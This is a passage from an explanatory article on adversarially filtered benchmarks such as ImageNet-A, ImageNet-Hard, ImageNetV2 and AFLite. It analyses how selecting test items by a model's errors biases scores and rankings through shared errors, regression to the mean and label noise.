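Because of the limit of 15 photographs per wrong label, ImageNet-A covers a wide range of mistakes but does not reflect how often each one happens. To reach 1,452 photographs, the shortlist must contain at least 97 different wrong labels. If ResNet-50 had mistaken a thousand dragonflies for one class, that mistake would count no more than one it had made 15 times.

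The last selection step depends on human judgement. The students spent several months on the dataset and memorised the classes so they could reject pictures showing more than one class. With more time they could have kept hundreds more dragonfly pictures, so the 80 they chose probably reflect their taste as well as the quality of the pictures.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. But the filter had removed photographs that ResNet-50 could recognise, and the students had removed photographs that looked unclear to them. Both steps make the gap between people and models larger than it would be on a random sample of the downloaded photographs.

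Later papers sometimes describe the filter differently. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes it as also removing the classifier's low-confidence mistakes, which would leave only confident ones. The rule in the original paper instead limits confidence in the correct class. If ResNet-50 gives 20% to a wrong class and 5% to the correct one, the original rule keeps the photograph, but the other would probably remove it. Anyone who repeats the procedure with a new filter model should use the original rule.

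### ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNet-O, to test whether a classifier becomes less confident when a picture shows objects from none of the classes it was trained on. They started from ImageNet-22K, a collection with many more classes, and removed the 1,000 that ResNet-50 was trained on. They reversed the ImageNet-A criterion by keeping pictures that ResNet-50 assigned to one of those 1,000 classes with high confidence, and then selected 2,000 by hand.

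On ImageNet-O, models were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is 100% if a model is always less confident about unfamiliar pictures than about familiar ones. ResNet-50 reached 16.2% and the best transformer 24.8%, compared with about 16.7% for random scores. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, attribute most of this apparent difficulty to evaluation choices. AUPR depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. ImageNet-O has 2,000 unfamiliar pictures and 10,000 familiar ones, so random scores give an AUPR of about one in six.

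### Scores on ImageNet-A

The table shows some of the accuracies that Hendrycks and colleagues report. Random guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5% accuracy. Res2Net is a ResNet with redesigned internal blocks, and DeiT is a vision transformer.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.15% |
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
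| VGG-16 | 2.63% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| DeiT-tiny | 7.25% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6% |
| DeiT-small | 19.0% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

The models used to filter the images should score zero, so the researchers trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch as a baseline. Other papers give different figures for ResNet-50. Li and colleagues report 0.00%, and *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) reports 3.2%. Versions of ResNet-50 differ slightly, so the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) specifies that the dataset contains failures of the PyTorch version. A method that raises ResNet-50's score to 6% could therefore appear to gain six points or about three, depending on the baseline.

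Changes in training helped ResNet-50 only a little. The best data augmentation, CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised accuracy from 2.17% to 7.3%. Adversarial training lowered it to 1.68%. Pretraining on about 14 million images, ten times the usual number, gave 11.4%. When the researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, it still scored below 2% on the rest.

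Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that better architectures are a more promising route to robustness than data augmentation or more labelled data. This comparison is not quite fair, because the photographs were chosen to fool ResNet-50. All of the training experiments used ResNet-50, to isolate the effect of training, while the architecture experiments tried other architectures.

### Shared weaknesses or distance from ResNet-50?

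The paper's main claim is that classifiers share weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues point to earlier work in which most adversarial perturbations transferred only within a model family, whereas their photographs fooled every family they tested. DeiT-base, which uses no convolutions, should still get most of these photographs right if its errors are unrelated to ResNet-50's, but it gets only 28% right. Some of the drop may come from web photographs being harder in general than ImageNet's, but this is unlikely to explain most of it, since the two filter models recognised, or came close to recognising, 89% of the dragonflies.

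Scores also rise with model size within each family, from 1.15% to 6.1% for plain ResNets and from 7.25% to 28.2% for DeiT. All three DeiT models have the same basic design, so how much that design differs from ResNet-50 can hardly explain why the largest scores about four times as high as the smallest.

Differences between model families are harder to interpret. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, tested six models on ImageNet-A and several other datasets. Two of those datasets, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, make a useful comparison because their creators did not choose images based on a model's errors. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings, and ObjectNet contains photographs with controlled backgrounds and camera angles.

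| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 10.1% | 14.2% | 1.8% |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 16.8% | 28.3% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 19.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 22.9% | 36.2% | 0.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 26.8% | 30.9% | 9.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 71.3% |

ResNet-50 beats AlexNet by 13 to 22 points on the other three datasets but scores lower than AlexNet on ImageNet-A. The filter is the obvious explanation, and it also seems to have lowered the score of ResNet-18, a smaller model of the same design. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 are within three points of each other on the other datasets, but VGG-16 gets almost twice as many ImageNet-A photographs right, a difference of about 100.

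ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, has the same ImageNet accuracy as ResNet-50. It scores four points higher on sketches and five points lower on ObjectNet, but nine points higher on ImageNet-A. At least part of that nine-point lead is probably because ImageNet-A was filtered using ResNet-50, a different kind of model. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet, leads ResNet-50 by at least 30 points on both sketches and ObjectNet. Those two datasets are unfiltered, so much of CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-A is likely to be real. However, Li and colleagues warn that training data from the internet may have a similar origin to ImageNet-A's photographs, and such leakage could raise CLIP's score.

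*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* tested whether the gap comes from training instead. ResNet-50 trained with the full recipe of DeiT-small gained only 1.3 points on ImageNet-A and stayed far below DeiT-small. The paper concludes that the recipe is not the main cause, but the retrained model has the same architecture as the filter model, so the distance explanation predicts the same result. ImageNet-C is a better check because it adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ordinary images without using a filter model. ResNet-50 stayed well behind there too, so some of the transformer's lead is probably real.

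Models closely related to ResNet-50 can also score high on ImageNet-A. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) converts convolutional layers of trained ResNets into self-attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate image patches. The largest of these models reached 39.8% on ImageNet-A with 320-pixel images. Pinto and colleagues compared newer convolutional networks with transformers on several tests, including ImageNet-A, and found no clear winner overall.

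Taori and colleagues looked for the effect of the filter across 204 models. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. On datasets not filtered with a model, the initial drop in accuracy is smaller, but later models close the gap slowly. The sharp bend at ResNet-50's own accuracy is hard to explain without the filter. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering does not necessarily produce a harder test for future models. They also ask whether the same would happen with AFLite, an algorithm that filters datasets automatically.

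These scores reflect both a model's ability and how much its errors differ from ResNet-50's. Telling the two apart requires an unfiltered sample from the same pool of photographs. Suppose ResNet-50 gets 8,900 of the pool's 10,000 photographs right, and the filtered set consists of the 1,100 it gets wrong. Two new models, D and E, each get 330 of those 1,100 right, so both score 30% on the filtered set.

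| Model | Right among ResNet-50's 1,100 errors | Right among the other 8,900 | Right in the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 8,900 | 8,900 |
| D | 330 | 8,800 | 9,130 |
| E | 330 | 8,300 | 8,630 |

Someone who sees only the filtered set cannot tell that model D is better than ResNet-50 on the pool and model E is worse. The ordinary ImageNet test can't show this either, because its images come from other sources and tend to be simpler. A random sample of the downloaded photographs would show it, provided that people checked the labels and discarded unclear pictures in the same way as for ImageNet-A.

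### Background, object size and zoom

ImageNet-A is difficult partly because of how the photographs frame their objects. Li and colleagues noticed that the objects are often small and the backgrounds cluttered or unusual, as in a photograph of a stingray lying on a shore. They asked ten volunteers to draw a box around the object in each photograph, cropped the photographs to these boxes, and retested several models.

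Reframing the photographs raised ResNet-50's score from 0% to 25.2%. Some of this gain would have followed from any change to the images, because the filter had removed every photograph that ResNet-50 recognised in its original framing and its score could only rise. Gains by models that were not used in the selection are better evidence. EfficientNet-B7, a stronger convolutional network, rose from 38.1% to 49.3%, so the original framing does make these photographs harder to recognise.

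Cropping removes background, but it also enlarges the object, because the classifier scales every image to a fixed size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on crops that kept the object at roughly its original size, and it reached 16.9%. They attribute the gain up to 16.9% mainly to the missing background, and the remaining eight points mainly to the larger object.

The volunteers also discarded 127 photographs (1.7%) that showed objects from several classes or an object they could not recognise even when they knew the label. One photograph labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance. Hand selection had therefore removed most, but not all, of the labelling mistakes that the filter lets through.

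Li and colleagues then made a new test set, ImageNet-A-Plus, with 3,286 images in which the object takes up about as much space as in ordinary ImageNet images. They again removed the images that ResNet-50 recognised after cropping, so ResNet-50 scores 0% on this set too. Two trained people labelled 600 of the images and got 79.5% and 76.7% right, well above the 49.6% that the best model reached on the whole set. Neither reached the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people on ImageNet-A, though that set has different images. Two other candidates had dropped out after failing a qualifying test on ordinary images, so an average person might do worse.

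Zooming in has a similar effect without anyone marking the objects. Taesiri and colleagues enlarged every ImageNet-A photograph and kept only the centre, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58% and ViT-B/32's from 9.6% to 24.7%. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, as *Corner Cases* (2025) points out, so zooming in usually keeps the object and removes distractions. Taesiri and colleagues warn that progress on ImageNet-A may partly reflect learning to zoom to the centre rather than recognising unusual objects.

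The ten-crop filter probably could not catch such cases. Standard processing shrinks an image until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts out a 224-pixel square. If Hendrycks and colleagues followed this procedure, all ten crops showed the object at the same size. A filter that also tried closer views would have removed many of the photographs now in ImageNet-A. When Taesiri and colleagues gave ResNet-50 the 36 most useful crops at different sizes and positions, it labeled 55.7% of the photographs correctly from at least one crop, compared with an estimated 18% for random guessing.

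Object size also affects comparisons between architectures. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) tested four modified ResNets, which scored 12% to 14% with 224-pixel images and 19% to 22% with 320-pixel ones. The larger images closed much of the gap to DeiT, possibly because of small objects, the paper suggests. Published scores often come from models with different input sizes. EfficientNet-B7, for example, reached its 38.1% with 600-pixel images, so part of its lead over a ResNet tested at 224 pixels comes from the higher resolution.

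### Later models and a new filter

The best models soon came close to the human estimate. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 score of 83.7% for EfficientNet-L2, a larger model that they say was trained on an extra 3.5 billion Instagram images. Taori and colleagues describe what appears to be the same model, but say it was trained on 300 million images from an internal Google dataset. CLIP scored 71.3%, also far above any score in the original paper.

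Taesiri and colleagues responded with a new test set, ImageNet-Hard, using CLIP ViT-L/14 as the filter model. They drew on seven existing datasets, including ImageNet-A, and kept images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 crops they tried. After label checks, 10,980 images remained. CLIP scores 1.9% on them, a higher-resolution version of CLIP 2.0%, AlexNet 7.3% and ResNet-50 14.7%. EfficientNet-L2 scores highest, at 39.0%. CLIP beat AlexNet by almost 70 points on ImageNet-A but scores below it on ImageNet-Hard, where CLIP was the filter. The researchers estimate that about 15% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard are wrong or doubtful, so small differences between models mean little.

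Researchers still use ImageNet-A to evaluate new models. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) uses it to measure "natural adversarial robustness" and describes it as images that cause failures in models trained on ImageNet. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes it as images that "standard models fail to classify". Neither description mentions ResNet-50, so readers who compare a ResNet's score with a transformer's may not realise that the photographs were chosen to fool a ResNet.

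## Why does a test set filtered by one model penalise that model and its relatives?

When a team keeps only the images that one model gets wrong, every other model's score depends on how often it makes the same mistakes. Models from the filtering model's family share more of its mistakes, so they score lower than equally accurate models from other families. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this family penalty exists but is smaller than the drop that filtering causes for all models. The filter also keeps some images that the model got wrong by chance or that are mislabelled, and both distort the scores further.

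### Equal models, unequal scores

Call the filter model A and a second model B. On the filtered set A scores zero by construction, and B's score is

P(B right | A wrong) = 1 − P(both wrong) / P(A wrong).

The fraction is the error overlap. Suppose A and three other models each classify 80% of the full pool correctly, so A misclassifies 20% of it.

| Model | Accuracy on the pool | Share of the pool that it and A both get wrong | Error overlap with A | Score on the filtered set |
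|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (filter model) | 80% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 4% | 20% | 80% |
| C | 80% | 12% | 60% | 40% |
| D | 80% | 18% | 90% | 10% |

Models A, B and D each miss 20% of the images in the pool, and the filtered set keeps only the images that A misses. A and B both miss 4% of the pool, which is the overlap expected by chance if their errors are unrelated, so B classifies 80% of the filtered set correctly. D makes almost the same errors as A and classifies only 10% correctly. B and D are equally accurate on the pool, so their ranking on the filtered set only shows how closely each model's errors match A's.

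A better model can even score lower than a worse one on the filtered set. Suppose a fifth model gets 90% of the pool right, and A also misses every image that the fifth model misses. The fifth model is then wrong on half of the filtered images and scores 50%, which is 30 points below B.

Studies often report the correlation r between two models' right and wrong answers instead of the error overlap. If both models have the error rate e, the share of the pool that both get wrong is e² + r·e(1 − e). Dividing this by e and subtracting the result from 1 gives

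score on the filtered set = (1 − e)(1 − r),

which is the accuracy on the pool multiplied by (1 − r). In the table, r is 0 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.875 for D.

### How many errors do model families share?

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared the answers of 17 models from eight families on about 20,000 questions about pictures. The correlation between two models averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. At 80% accuracy, the formula gives a relative of the filter model a score of about 26% and a model from another family about 38%. The conversion is rough, because the benchmark gives partial credit and the models' accuracies range from 60% to 86%. It still suggests that filtering would lower an unrelated model's score by about 42 points, and a relative's by about 11 more.

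Older figures for ImageNet classifiers imply a similar loss. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compared 66 models with an average accuracy of 75.6%. According to *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), two of these models were both right or both wrong about 25 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Half of that excess must come from images that both models miss. Two average models would therefore both miss about 18.5% of the images, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. Each model would share about 76% of its errors with the other, so a typical model would score about 24% on the images another model misses. Most of the models were convolutional networks, so this average may overstate the overlap between a convolutional network and a transformer.

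Some shared errors come from the images rather than from similarity between models. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten designs on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light for each pixel. Of the pixels that at least one model misclassified, 30% were misclassified by seven or more. In one run, all ten models missed the same 1,779 pixels, and in 83% of those wrong predictions the models mistook one particular class for another. A test set built from the pixels that any one of the ten misclassified would therefore also have lowered the scores of the other nine.

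Strong language models from rival companies also make similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. When two models both missed a multiple-choice question on the HELM leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, this agreement was about 7 points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they shared neither developer nor architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

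These agreement rates make it unlikely that the shared errors are coincidences, but they can't be converted into error overlap because they leave out questions that only one model misses. If image classifiers follow the same trend, a filter based on a leading model would lower the scores of other leading models too, while weak or unusual models would lose less. That would fit the results on ImageNet-Hard, where AlexNet scores higher than CLIP, the model used for filtering.

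A model's name also doesn't reliably show which other models it is related to. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. When Bugaud used an algorithm to group the 17 models by their errors alone, the groups only partly matched the known families.

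Other models may still be able to answer the questions that survive filtering, even when models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models. Those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Filtering with the best model would have left 9.5% of the questions, and at least one other model answered about five-sixths of those correctly.

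The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much filtering widens the gap between people and models. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for vision models trained on web data, uses error consistency, which measures how far the agreement between two sets of right and wrong answers exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could. When both accuracies are equal, error consistency equals r. Between models and people it ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. A person with the same 80% accuracy as the filter model would then score between 44% and 68% on the filtered set, compared with the 26% to 38% estimated above for other models. The figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is loose. If a person had done the filtering, models would have the advantage instead.

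### Bad luck in one training run

A retrained copy of the filter model usually scores above zero on the test set. Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so two runs of the same recipe miss slightly different images. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme on a second measurement because the luck behind the first result doesn't repeat.

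Suppose every run of A's training recipe misses the same 1,500 images in a pool of 10,000, has a 50% chance of missing each of another 1,000, and gets the rest right. Each run is then about 80% accurate. The filtered set contains the 1,500 images that every run misses and about 500 that A missed by chance. A retrained copy gets about 250 of those 500 right, so it scores about 12.5% on the filtered set, while A scores 0%. The copy also misses about 250 images that A got right, but the filter removed those. The copy therefore appears about 12.5 points better than A, even though both are equally accurate on the full pool.

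Let p be the probability that a new training run misses a given image. The expected score of a retrained copy is 1 − (mean of p²)/(mean of p), with both means taken over the whole pool. This score is zero only if every run misses the same images.

A stricter filter reduces the rebound. If the team keeps only images that two independent runs both miss, about 250 of the unlucky images remain alongside the 1,500, and a third run would score about 7% on this set. ImageNet-A's filter was even stricter, which explains why a newly trained ResNet-50 scored only about 2%.

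Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to make ResNet-50's errors differ from those of the filter models. They first trained the network on Places365, a collection of scenes, because earlier work suggested that networks trained on scenes learn different visual features. After further training on ImageNet, it scored 1.56%, slightly less than the ordinary ResNet-50. Training first on different data was apparently not enough to give a model of the same architecture different errors.

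Regression to the mean matters most when researchers claim to have improved the filter model. In the example above, suppose a new training method raises A's score on the filtered set from 0% to 15%. Retraining A with the old recipe would have raised it to 12.5%, so the new method has added at most 2.5 points. The fair baseline is the average score of several retrained copies, whose individual scores would vary by about half a point.

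*Phantom Gains* (2026) addresses the same problem in tests of whether language models improve themselves. The study selected problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts. The average solve rate on the selected problems was 52.2% in those attempts and 55.2% in a new measurement with 128 attempts. Using the first figure as the baseline would have shown a 3-point gain even though the model had not changed. The study uses the new measurement, which is independent of the selection, so luck during selection cannot be mistaken for improvement.

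### ImageNetV2: selection on a noisy human score

The same bias can arise when people select the examples. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether years of tuning on the same test images had inflated ImageNet scores. It introduced a new test set, ImageNetV2, made up of 10,000 Flickr photographs as similar as possible to the originals.

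To match the difficulty, the researchers showed each candidate photograph to at least ten paid annotators, who selected the pictures that belonged to a given class. They called the share of annotators who selected an image its selection frequency. They also measured this for some of the original images, then drew ten new images per class to match the original distribution of selection frequencies. The average was 0.73 for the new images and 0.71 for the old ones. Accuracy was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, with an average drop of 11.8.

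The matching step strongly affected this result. When Recht and colleagues instead took the ten most widely accepted images of each class, the average share rose to 0.93, and models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. Both versions contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, but average accuracy differed by about 14 points. Even a small error in the shares could therefore noticeably change measured accuracy.

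Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the matching contained such an error. Ten annotators give only a noisy estimate of the share of a very large group that would accept an image. The estimates are unbiased, but selecting images by them introduces a bias because the Flickr candidates included more doubtful images than ImageNet did.

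Suppose there are only two kinds of image. Nine in ten people would accept a clear image, and half would accept a doubtful one. Suppose also that clear images make up 90% of ImageNet but only 10% of the Flickr candidates. Among the images that exactly nine of ten annotators accepted, about 0.3% of those from ImageNet are doubtful, compared with about 18% of those from Flickr. The two groups have the same measured acceptance rate, but the Flickr group is harder.

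Engstrom and colleagues derive a general formula for a simple case in which the true shares in both sources follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With n annotators per image, a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the matched set looks like ImageNet and the rest looks like unfiltered Flickr, where α and β describe the Flickr distribution. Adding annotators therefore shrinks the bias but never removes it. If α and β both equal 2, 29% of the set looks like unfiltered Flickr with ten annotators, and 9% does with forty.

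The researchers then collected new judgements from 40 annotators per image. The average share was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, which had previously had the higher average. Both averages rose, probably because this study accepted only annotators with a good record. But changes in the annotation procedure cannot explain the whole result, because the bias also appears in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with some of the annotators and held out the others' answers, the first group's judgements overstated the average share by 2 to 3 points. Matching with five annotators instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points.

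They estimated how much of the drop would remain if the true shares matched.

| Method | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new shares | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a standard correction for remaining noise (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| A statistical model of the true shares | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

Noisy matching accounts for 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop, by the last estimate. The exact figure depends on the assumed shape of the distributions, but simple reweighting alone removes half of the drop. Engstrom and colleagues think that differences between annotators, which they did not model, might explain more of it. The original images also had to pass two groups of annotators, years apart, while the new images had to pass only the second.

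Hendrycks and colleagues misread this work when they cite it as showing that accuracy drops by less than 3.6% on ImageNetV2. Models score 11 to 14 points lower on that test set, and the matching error explains all but an estimated 3.6 points of the drop.

Recht and colleagues found that each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet brought about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, which they saw as evidence that years of tuning had not produced diminishing returns. The correction also lowers this gain to 1.01 ± 0.09 points. This still shows no diminishing returns, but later models no longer have a clear extra advantage on the new images.

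Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, propose another explanation. Many photographs show several objects, and a model loses credit if it names one that the annotation leaves out. When they tested 315 models with a score that accepts every valid label, the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 became much smaller. They also cite an earlier hand check of 1,000 images from each set, in which 30.0% of the ImageNet images and 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 images had more than one valid label. That difference is only about twice its standard error. Even if models failed on all the additional multi-label images, that would account for only 4.4 points of the drop. The rest of the effect would have to come from ImageNetV2's multi-label images being harder, for example because they show more objects. The two explanations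 may also overlap, because annotators may be less likely to accept a picture in which the named object is one of several.

### Wrong labels survive the filter

As in the dragonfly example, filtering by a model's errors concentrates labelling mistakes, and the effect grows with the filter model's accuracy. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 images in a pool (2%) have a wrong label, and the filter model misclassifies 10% of the 9,800 correctly labelled images. The filter keeps 980 real errors. It also keeps all 200 mislabelled images, since a model that recognises the object disagrees with the label. Mislabelled images then make up 200 of 1,180 survivors, or about 17%. For a mislabelled share m and an error rate e on correctly labelled images, the share among the survivors is

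m / (m + (1 − m)e).

With a better filter model whose error rate is 5%, only 490 real errors remain and the mislabelled share rises to about 29%. With an error rate of 1%, the mislabelled share would be about 67%. A team that switches to a stronger filter model therefore needs to check labels more carefully.

The calculation assumes that the filter model always counts as wrong on a mislabelled image. But the model may repeat the labelling mistake, for example if its training data contained the same confusion. If its answer matched the wrong label on a quarter of the 200 images, 150 would remain and their share would fall from 17% to 13%.

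Wrong labels lower the highest score a model can reach. With 17% of the labels wrong, a classifier that recognised every object would score 83%. Wrong labels also make models look more alike than they are. If a second model misses 10% of the correctly labelled images, independently of the filter model, it gets 882 of the 1,180 survivors right, or 75%, compared with 88% on the whole pool. The wrong labels account for the whole drop, because the second model still misses only 10% of the correctly labelled survivors.

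An ordinary dataset could plausibly have 2% of its examples mislabelled. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset by Model Consensus* (2021) used agreement between models to look for faults in ImageNetV2, and proposed relabelling 2.9% of the images and removing another 5.2%. Some of those proposals may be wrong, since they rely on the models' predictions.

Filtering concentrates missing labels in the same way. Vasudevan and others, cited by Anzaku and colleagues, reviewed the mistakes of top ImageNet classifiers and found that nearly half were valid names for something in the picture. If a team filtered with one of those classifiers and skipped the human check, the classifier could have given a reasonable answer for nearly half of the "hard" images. Checking reduces the problem but may not remove it, since doubtful labels remain in ImageNet-Hard.

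## Do model rankings survive a change of filter model?

Rankings often change when a different model does the filtering, at least if that model is strong and works alone. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language datasets with 18 models in turn, and the rankings varied with the filter. Some of this variation is noise, because heavy filtering pushes all the scores close together, but noise doesn't explain why models so regularly dropped in the rankings when the filter shared their pretrained base.

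### How AFLite works

Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), an algorithm its inventors had used to build a set of commonsense puzzles. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) then tested it on ImageNet and several language datasets. The goal was to remove examples that models answer from accidental cues, such as a word that happens to appear mostly with one label. Nobody has to identify the cues, because AFLite removes examples whose labels are easy to predict from the filter model's features.

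1. Train the filter model, here EfficientNet-B7, on 20% of the training images and set those images aside.
2. Run every other image through the filter model and store its features, the 2,560 numbers that the network computes before it picks a class.
3. Split the images at random 64 times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on the features of about 32,700 images and let it predict the labels of the rest.
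4. Give each image a predictability score, the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
5. Remove up to 33,600 images with the highest scores, then return to step 3 with the images that are left.

On ImageNet, AFLite stops when the dataset reaches a target size. In the language experiments, it stops when too few examples have a score of at least 0.75. Repeating the filtering steps makes the filtered dataset harder. On one language dataset, Le Bras and colleagues also filtered once with a single model, keeping as many examples as AFLite did. A strong model scored 72.1% on that version and 62.6% on the AFLite version.

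### One filter model on ImageNet, three on SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues report that they kept 40% of ImageNet, although their appendix gives a target size of 640,000 images, which would be half of the training set. EfficientNet-B7, the strongest model, scored 84.4% on the ordinary validation set and 63.5% on the filtered one. The training sets also differed, because the researchers trained the second version only on the filtered images. EfficientNet-B7 scored 78.8% when trained on a random 40% of ImageNet, so the smaller training set probably explains between five and six of the 21 points lost, and the filtering explains the rest.

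| Model | All training data | Random 40% | Filtered 40%, filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 (filter model) | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7% | 78.6% | 62.2% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | 75.1% | 57.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.1% | 70.1% | 52.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.3% | 69.6% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.4% | 65.9% | 46.9% |

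The last two columns rank the eight models in the same order, with the filter model on top. ImageNet-A's filtering reduced its filter model's accuracy to nearly zero, but AFLite's is less severe. Its linear classifiers train on only about 33 images per class, so a fully trained EfficientNet-B7 can recognise many images that they misclassify. The filtering may still slightly penalise models from the filter model's family. With a random 40%, EfficientNet-B0 falls between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, but it scores 50.2% on the filtered test, where a ResNet of the same accuracy would be expected to score about 51.3%. This one-point difference could easily come from the training runs, and with only one filter model the experiment can't show how another would have affected the ranking.

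Le Bras and colleagues tried three filter models on SNLI. These were ESIM, an older kind of network, and the transformers BERT and RoBERTa. SNLI tests natural language inference, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Tested model | No filter | ESIM filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
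| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |

The three models rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them vary. RoBERTa leads BERT by 1.3 points without a filter, by 4.2 points when ESIM filters the data, by 5.6 when RoBERTa does, and by 9.6 when BERT does. Someone who saw only the BERT-filtered column would greatly overestimate RoBERTa's advantage. With more models, or models closer in ability, shifts of this size would change the order.

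### Eighteen filter models

In these experiments each filter changed the training data as well as the test, whereas Phang and colleagues changed only the test. They fully trained each of their 18 models on unfiltered data, three times from different random starts, and used those same trained models throughout. To obtain features for AFLite, they trained a separate copy of each model on a small part of the training data. They used every model as a filter model and tested every model against each filter, which gives 324 pairs for each dataset.

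They also changed AFLite itself. The original trains its linear classifiers on examples from the same pool that it filters. Phang and colleagues trained the classifiers only on training examples, then used them to score the evaluation examples and removed every evaluation example that scored at least 0.75. For most filter models, the first round removed more than half of the evaluation examples.

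The models ranged from a BERT variant with about 45 million parameters to a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeBERTa, which was then among the strongest models of this kind. Two of the datasets, SNLI and the more varied MNLI, test natural language inference. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

Stronger filter models lowered the scores of nearly all models on all four datasets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with DeBERTa v3 Large, the strongest filter model. Guessing among the three labels would give 33%. Scores fell less on the two multiple-choice sets, where most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest filters. Phang and colleagues suspect that these questions were already harder, so the linear classifiers could not pick out the easy ones as reliably.

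The weakest models were an exception, doing slightly better on three of the datasets as the filter model became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models may get some examples right that strong models miss, and a strong filter model keeps those examples. They also suggest that weak models rely on simple shortcuts. A weak filter model would then keep mainly the examples on which those shortcuts fail, and other weak models would score below chance on them.

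The ranking of the 18 models depended on the filter model, even when Phang and colleagues ignored cases in which a model was tested on examples filtered with its own base model. Strong filters distorted the order most on MNLI and SNLI. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, better models still tended to rank higher, though their exact order varied.

When the filter used a model's own pretrained base, the model fell several places in the ranking, except for the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. No model rose in any of the 72 combinations of model and dataset. The copy that supplied the filter's features and the copy that was tested had been trained separately, so they shared only the base and some training examples.

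### How much of the reshuffling is noise?

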